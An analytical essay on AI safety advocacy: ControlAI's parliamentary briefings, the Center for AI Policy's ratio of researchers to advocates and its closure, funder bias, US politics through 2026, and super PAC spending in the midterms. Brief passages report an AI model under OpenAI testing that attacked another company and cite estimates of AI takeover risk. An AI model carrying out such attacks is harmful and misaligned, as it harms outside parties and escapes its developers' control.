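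On 30 November, Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), a principle that falls well short of a ban. It is hard to say who deserves credit. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham quotes a letter that had just arrived from the AI Security Institute, the government's own research body, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models. Byrne, an MP, points to a parliamentary report from two weeks earlier. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office and may have made MPs readier to raise the subject, but the evidence Burnham read out came from researchers.

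Some experimental evidence shows that contact can change votes. In field experiments, legislators randomly selected to hear from constituents became more likely to support a bill, by about 12 percentage points in Michigan and 20 in New Hampshire. Those messages came from voters and concerned a bill already under consideration. A professional advocate explaining an unfamiliar danger is in a weaker position. However, lgonza credits more than 10,000 emails from British constituents with only five to ten of ControlAI's supporters, so the briefings seem to have won over most of them.

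### How much charisma does it take?

A commenter on Wasil's dialogue claimed that policy work demands an extreme combination of social skills, perhaps charisma at the 99th or even the 99.9th percentile and a sense of humour close to a professional comedian's. On this view, sociable people at the 90th percentile would struggle, and the AI safety community would somewhat underrate the odds of success, estimating perhaps 30% when the true figure was about 40%. The commenter thought the community might still find people with the necessary talent. If this is right, advocacy could be neglected and still be a poor choice for nearly everyone reading the argument.

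Reports from people who tried it suggest a lower bar, at least for getting started. Wasil had written for a student political magazine but had done little policy work. García Martínez found that cold emails worked better than expected and that repeated, friendly follow-ups did not annoy anyone. Some of ControlAI's best briefers have technical research backgrounds. García Martínez thinks lawmakers, who meet confident people all day, respond better to someone who knows the details and admits what lies outside their expertise. ControlAI's results abroad also suggest this lower bar. According to lgonza, one employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, while the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in the US briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices.

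These accounts come from people who did well enough to write about it. One person who moved to Washington in 2018 to work on AI policy blamed their failure on social ineptitude, and advised others to visit first and ask people there for a frank opinion. Getting a meeting may also take much less talent than persuading a committee chair to spend political capital. Wasil doubted that emails on any other issue would have received as many replies, since AI was suddenly fashionable and few offices knew much about it. But ControlAI began its briefings more than a year later and in another country, so the opportunity wasn't confined to the spring of 2023.

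García Martínez compares briefing to tennis, which people learn by playing. A beginner's first dozen meetings are therefore partly practice on real legislators. Wasil rehearsed with acquaintances who were policymakers, asked them for blunt criticism, and started with lower-stakes meetings. Given Ngo's point about fit, being adequate at this work is not enough reason for a technical researcher to switch to it.

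### Levin's conditions, and a complaint from Congress

In the exchange with Wasil under *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*, Trevor Levin wrote that the most important thing about any kind of advocacy is to do it well, especially where a clumsy attempt could spoil things for others. Levin thought advocates should make accurate claims that go no further than the evidence, avoid misleading implications and make clear how confident they are. Levin was "very, very nervous" about winning quick victories with bad arguments. Other things equal, Levin also wanted advocates to avoid making enemies, by keeping the issue somewhat bipartisan and not further alienating mainstream machine-learning researchers or those who work on AI bias, but admitted that this would sometimes mean giving up a lot.

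ControlAI had already frustrated Levin with its 2023 campaign against responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to take stronger precautions as their models become more capable. Levin agreed that these policies were insufficient but thought ControlAI should have focused on saying so rather than calling them counterproductive, which might discourage companies from adopting any policy at all.

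The statement ControlAI later took to Parliament meets Levin's standard of accuracy rather better. Its first sentence says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called extinction risk from AI a global priority, which they did in a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023. Wasil helped draft the Center's statement and thought the work had been over 100 times more impactful than many of their other projects. García Martínez brings the list of signatories to meetings because a campaigner has little authority to make the case alone. In arguing for a ban, García Martínez makes a stronger claim, that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably". Few experts would say that anybody now knows how to control a superintelligence, but many researchers would dispute that prediction.

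Levin mentioned that even Congress had started to complain about the rigour of AI safety arguments. The complaint was a letter of 14 December 2023 from six leaders of the House science committee, three from each party, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. The new institute was going to fund outside research. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023), the six wrote that findings in the field "are often self-referential" and lack the quality that comes from answering expert critics. They also wrote that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, and asked for a briefing before any money went out. Levin disagreed with most of their specific examples.

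The letter criticized research, so sending more lobbyists to the committee would not have answered it. Advocates who rely on a weak paper are open to the same criticisms as the paper, so better research makes advocacy more valuable. The damage does not seem to have lasted. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, one of the Republicans who signed the letter, later announced a bill to make permanent the evaluation work of the same institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

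### Did working with Biden lose the Republicans?

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. It was probably the biggest early success for people who wanted federal oversight of frontier AI. Critics inside and outside the safety community have since argued that it left their cause worse off with Republicans. They say that working through a Democratic White House made AI safety look like a Democratic cause, and that the order tied it to the party's other aims for AI, such as protecting civil rights. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

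Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP, replied that the problem was advocacy aimed at only one party. If so, the remedy is more advocacy, directed at Republicans. Wasil's account gives Green-Lowe's explanation some support. Among the few people who talked to policymakers, more had focused on the executive branch than on Congress, because it could act faster. But lobbying a president's staff mostly means lobbying one party, and the next president can easily cancel an executive order.

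Neither side can show what Republicans would have done without the order. Trump revoked it along with dozens of other Biden measures, so the revocation alone is weak evidence of a particular grievance about AI safety, though the Republican platform did single out the order. Technology investors were also moving towards Trump in 2024, and they had their own reasons for disliking regulation. Britain offers a partial comparison. A Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute there, and its Labour successor kept it. García Martínez found that a lawmaker's background usually mattered more than their party. But British parties had not yet taken sides on the question, which made it easier to talk to all of them.

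The Republican backlash was also less complete than Vance's speech suggested. The American institute survived with a new name and a changed mission. In May 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP announced that its Republican chairman and leading Democrat both wanted the institute to do more about AI in China (*House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025). That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, according to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). After a model that OpenAI was testing attacked another company, the Republican senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless" (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026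 midterms and beyond*).

Trump's own position has shifted back and forth. His executive order of June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a de facto licensing system. In September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Two weeks later, he told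 foreign leaders that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

The strongest version of the backlash argument looks wrong, because an administration that had written off AI safety as a Democratic project would be unlikely to do all this. Something was still lost, since Biden's order made reporting compulsory, while the June framework is voluntary on paper and unpredictable in practice. Green-Lowe's remedy is also hard to credit with the change, because more capable models and publicised incidents gave officials reasons to act even without lobbying.

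### SB 1047 and the case against a mass movement

Some people think the opposition grew out of the fight over a California bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. They argue that investors, AI companies and prominent Democrats who had paid little attention to safety legislation came together to defeat the bill, and afterwards had the contacts and the motive to fight similar bills elsewhere. García Martínez cites plans by technology companies and investors to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 midterms through two political action committees.

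The fight probably had some such effect, but the industry had growing sums at stake and would probably have organised against whichever serious bill came first. The defeat also led to a narrower law. Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations and, a year after the veto, signed Wiener's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Policy research helped advocates win this law, though it does less than they had asked for in 2024.

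Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, drew a broader lesson in 2025, arguing against building a mass movement for AI safety. Leicht worried that such a movement would be hard to steer. It would need allies with other grievances against AI, and their demands could crowd out precise measures against catastrophic risk. It would also provoke a stronger countermovement, and safety advocates would lose their reputation as careful experts, which was the reason people had listened to them. Elmore had wanted public pressure because quiet expertise seemed too weak to stop the companies.

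Events in 2026 lend some support to each of them. Voters' anger about AI in the midterm campaigns was largely about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so a movement that followed its members could easily have drifted away from extinction risk. But that anger grew without much help from the safety community, and this supports Elmore's point that AI would become political anyway. The alliance FLI assembled in 2026 has also so far kept supporters on both the left and the right. Leicht's argument applies least to work like Wasil's, since a meeting about a draft bill doesn't require a mass movement. ControlAI now does both kinds of work, with a mailing list of over 200,000 people alongside its briefings, and calls its work in the US "strictly non-partisan".

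## The Center for AI Policy and the count of researchers and advocates

CAIP was just starting when Wasil introduced its founder to friendly staffers in 2023, and it went on to lobby Congress full time for about two years. In 2025, as CAIP was running out of money, its director, Green-Lowe, tried to quantify the imbalance that Wasil and others had complained about. Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

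### Whom the count includes

Green-Lowe compiled the count from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, and sorted people mostly by job title. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, while government relations and communications staff counted as advocates. Green-Lowe divided managers and support staff by their colleagues' work. The count covers people who seem to favour some active governance of AI. It excludes technical safety researchers, government employees, most professors and students, and groups that mainly recruit people or run conferences.

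Green-Lowe left out CAIP's own ten staff, expecting them to need new jobs soon. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to 1. Green-Lowe also left out 64 researchers at three institutes based in Britain and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI capabilities. Adding those 86 people to the original count would raise the ratio to about 5 to 1, the figure a former CAIP colleague thought more realistic. But a count that includes British researchers should also include British advocates, such as ControlAI's.

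The list of names is unpublished because some organisations prefer not to be known for AI safety. Green-Lowe offered to show it privately to people with a specific objection, and said that compiling it had taken only a few hours, so others could repeat it.

Sorting people by job title is a bigger problem for the count than the missing names, because some researchers, like the explainers Levin praised, also do advocacy. Green-Lowe accounted for this by assuming that 200 researchers each spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals. That removes the equivalent of 20 researchers and adds the equivalent of 10 advocates, leaving roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to 1. If the researchers spent 30% of their time on advocacy, the ratio would fall to about 1.6 to 1. Researchers outnumber advocates in both cases, but the size of the gap depends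 on a guess about how much time researchers spend on advocacy.

### Does a small team need so many researchers?

Green-Lowe argued that there should be more advocates than researchers, not the reverse, because research on AI governance mostly works by making advocates more effective and so is worth more when there are more of them. A surveyor is worth hiring on a building site with 1,000 workers, but if only two people are building houses, both should be putting up walls. Similarly, a paper that makes every advocate slightly more persuasive does very little good in a field with 56 advocates, though it would do a lot in a field with thousands.

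Much research is also several steps away from a law. Somebody has to turn a general analysis into a policy idea, somebody else has to draft the idea as a bill, and an advocate has to persuade legislators to pass it. Green-Lowe listed eleven policies that researchers had proposed, often years earlier, but that nobody had drafted in detail. Congressional offices also lacked basic facts. In December 2024 at least five were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and a district office director later asked for material explaining what a data centre was. Advocates can fill these gaps without new research.

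A formula makes the argument easier to test, though it is only an illustration because nobody has measured its quantities. Suppose that results vary as A^a × R^b, where A is the number of advocates and R the number of researchers. Then 1% more advocates raises results by about a%, and 1% more researchers by about b%. One extra advocate therefore raises results by a fraction of about a/A, and one extra researcher by about b/R. With a fixed number of staff, the best split makes these fractions equal, because otherwise moving someone from one kind of work to the other would improve results. The best ratio of researchers to advocates, R/A, is therefore b/a.

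The 2025 split is best only if b is 3.6 times a. If the two kinds of work matter equally, an extra advocate is worth 3.6 times as much as an extra researcher. With both exponents at 0.5, dividing the 258 staff evenly would raise results by about 22%. Green-Lowe wanted advocates to outnumber researchers, which is best only if a is larger than b. The case for moving just a few people from research to advocacy is much easier to make, since it requires only that b be less than 3.6 times a.

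However, the formula leaves out several things. It gives a result of zero when there are no advocates, but research can still influence companies and agencies. A company can adopt a safety test that its staff read about, and an agency that asks for comments has to look at what researchers send. The formula also treats people as interchangeable. If a equals b, moving a researcher into advocacy is worthwhile as long as the newcomer is at least 28% as effective as a typical advocate. That threshold seems low, but the formula can't produce a negative number, so it doesn't account for clumsy advocates, who can leave an office less willing to listen than before.

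### What CAIP did

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Much of that team left soon after the first professional hires that winter, and CAIP reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025. It averaged about six full-time posts over its life. Green-Lowe reported that it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, ran 20 events, and published 14 research papers and 122 blog posts. Its publications made it partly a research organisation, though a small one.

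CAIP also wrote the kind of draft law that staffers had asked Wasil for. Its model bill, published in April 2024, would have set up a small government office to oversee the most advanced AI systems. A revised version a year later relied more on private auditors, to appeal to Republicans. Developers would have to pay for audits, and the office could block the release of a system if it found an audit inadequate. Companies that sold large numbers of AI chips would have to report those sales. No member of Congress introduced the bill.

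CAIP's best evidence of influence is that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their bills. According to Green-Lowe, some edits gave a safety office more power and others protected the financial independence of safety officials. The offices belonged to fairly senior members. Green-Lowe did not name them because that would have broken Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the three bills passed, which Green-Lowe reasonably blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress.

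The Nucleic Acid Screening Act would have spent $5 million on ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it, even though endorsing a cheap and fairly uncontroversial bill takes very little work. This lack of endorsements is better evidence that advocacy was neglected than any ratio of job titles, though it doesn't show whether more endorsements would have got the bill passed.

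Wasil had worried that staffers are polite to everyone. Green-Lowe answered that low-level staff might humour a lobby group once or twice, but that CAIP had met repeatedly with legislative directors and committee lawyers, who also came to it for advice. Several offices invited proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and CAIP submitted fifteen. CAIP hoped that these staffers would call again after an AI accident, when Congress might be ready for a stronger law, but it closed before anyone could find out whether they would.

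A former staff member who wrote about the closure said "we don't really know" whether the work had an impact. The same account lists several mistakes. CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. People familiar with the funders told the writer that these problems explained CAIP's difficulty in raising money better than any general dislike of advocacy, and the writer came to give the problems more weight. Nobody the writer spoke to thought CAIP had done harm, though few people would say so to a former employee.

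### Were the funders biased?

According to the same account, funders had two general worries about advocacy. One was that a mediocre group takes up policymakers' time that a better one could use. The former staff member replied that meetings can also create interest, and cited Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who came to CAIP's demonstration day and later attended other AI safety events. One congressman is weak evidence, and Foster, a physicist, was perhaps easier to interest than most members of Congress.

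The other worry was that advocacy can divide the political parties or lock in a bad law. The former staff member found this more persuasive and thought it justified a higher standard for advocacy grants, though not as high as the one funders had set. CAIP had tried to reduce the risk by working with both parties.

Green-Lowe suspected a simpler reason, that researchers run the grantmaking and fund people like themselves. In a second count, covering five large AI safety funders, Green-Lowe found the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with political experience, or 3.8 to 1. That is close to the earlier 3.6, but the similarity can't show whether the funders shaped the field or the field shaped the funders. A field made up mostly of researchers would supply researchers to its funders even if every grant decision were sound. Green-Lowe had also just lost a funding battle,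 and both counts depend on judgement calls about people's careers. Only one of the grantmakers definitely qualified as a political expert, and the other four come from counting people with less experience as fractions and adding them up.

Still, some evidence supports the charge. Some of the funders corrected facts in Green-Lowe's draft, but none explained to Green-Lowe's satisfaction how they judged political work without political staff. Levin had admitted in 2023 that Open Philanthropy needed time to hire people who could judge advocacy, and it hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after deciding not to fund CAIP. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP more than once, and Open Philanthropy recommended a significant grant to another Washington advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. American tax law also matters, because donors can't deduct gifts to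 groups that mainly lobby, and many foundations can't easily support them. CAIP's weaknesses, the tax rules and the funders' backgrounds probably all played a part, and CAIP's case alone doesn't show how much each one mattered.

The former staff member also claimed that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, which is a rough best guess. Public grant lists suggested less than 2%, but they omit many political grants, and the writer's 90% confidence range was 1–15%. Someone who knew the field guessed 2.5%, or $20 million of the roughly $800 million spent each year. The figure covers only direct advocacy, so it leaves out a lot of media and public education work. It fits the staff count fairly well, since $20 million spread over 56 advocates is about $360,000 each, which is believable if it includes offices and outside lobbyists. At 15%, the amount would be over $2 million each,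 so the top of the range looks too high unless most of the money went on advertising. However, the two figures can't confirm each other, because the funding total includes technical research and the staff count doesn't.

### The argument in 2026

Charbel Raphael repeated Green-Lowe's figure in a July 2026 post, but the post's summary applied it to all of US AI safety, while the count covers only governance. Adding technical researchers would greatly raise the ratio of researchers to advocates, so the mistake makes advocates seem a larger share of AI safety than they are. Charbel Raphael proposed one advocate for each researcher, or even three. In the formula above, three advocates per researcher is best only if a is three times b, which is a much stronger claim than saying that advocacy should have more people.

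The main new argument, made by Charbel Raphael, was that policymakers need to hear the same message from several independent groups. He cited research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective persuasion methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He inferred that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser should achieve almost nothing. If he is right, funders are wrong to treat a second group as redundant or to worry that it uses up time. However, the doorstep research concerned voters, and an adviser whose job is to follow AI may respond quite differently.

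Charbel Raphael also used estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, to show what political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of AI taking over at about 45% if the world tries no harder than it does today, and 19% under a strong international agreement (an earlier estimate was 7%). These figures estimate the benefit of an agreement, but not how much one more advocate would raise the chance of getting one. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control over AI or AI that matches humans, up from a handful in early 2023. The increase could be due to very effective work by a few dozen advocates or to advances in AI itself.

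Replies to the post were mostly friendly, though some readers challenged its evidence. Charbel Raphael had written that fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI mentioned existential risk. A reader who had an AI model check the submissions found that 7% mentioned loss of control or something similar. Charbel Raphael accepted that the original keyword search was too narrow, but stood by the 1% figure for submissions that mentioned extinction or human disempowerment. Another commenter doubted that known safety measures were sufficient, but thought a decent share of researchers below the top tier should move to advocacy if they had some aptitude for it. A professional advocate who had once lobbied for companies said that industry lobbyists had "an enormous amount of audience data", and that this kind of research makes each hour of advocacy more effective.

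Leaders in the field seem to have moved the same way. Before a meeting on existential risk in February 2026, the organisers surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, corporate advocacy, and policy and governance were among the top choices, while only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth. Because the question was about additional resources, the survey bears on marginal value more directly than a staff count does, but the answers are opinions, and "policy and governance" could also mean research. One critic estimated that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject.

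Advocates also point to the size of the opposition. Green-Lowe cited 299 corporate lobbyists. A commenter objected that hired lobbyists divide their time among many clients, and that several at one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm in 2024. Green-Lowe replied that the number still mattered because at least one of 299 people would notice a bill, but agreed that total spending would be a better measure. Bloomberg Government's figure of $130 million for AI lobbying in 2025 is more than six times the $20 million guess for safety advocacy, though not all of that lobbying opposed safety rules.

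### Election money and the midterms

The balance looks very different in elections. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections. Those on the industry's side spent $27.9 million of this, and those that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Another tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), puts the total at $79 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a much larger figure of $250 million, but this includes $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry, leaving about $80 million for AI.

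In one election cycle, the side that wanted stronger rules had therefore spent more than twice what the former CAIP staff member thought all direct advocacy received in a year. But most of this money did not come from the funders who rejected CAIP. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, the main network backing safety rules. Other groups on that side got money from teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and cared more about who controls AI than about catastrophe. The industry's total may be too low, because the trackers count only spending for or against particular candidates. Its main network, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million in 2025, mostly from investors and OpenAI's president, and according to Stan had just over $20 million left.

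The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The industry's network, Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost in November to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two more competitive races that the network entered and lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts South Carolina as the only competitive one, but agrees that the industry's groups did poorly and writes that those supporting safety "won big".

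Most of this probably had little to do with the money. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and Gage reports that the Democrats Public First backed won, while the Republicans it backed mostly lost. If its support had decided races, those Republicans should have done better. All 11 candidates targeted by two other groups lost, but nearly all were Republicans in a terrible year for the party.

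It is also unclear how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits the backlash with helping Democrats in key races. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local contests. Either way, opposing data centres is different from supporting the audits and licences that CAIP wanted.

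The money may still affect how Congress behaves. Hashim expects members to fear the industry's super PACs less after these results, and predicts that a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models will pass in early 2027. The bill would need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Public First supported Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who will be one of the new members.
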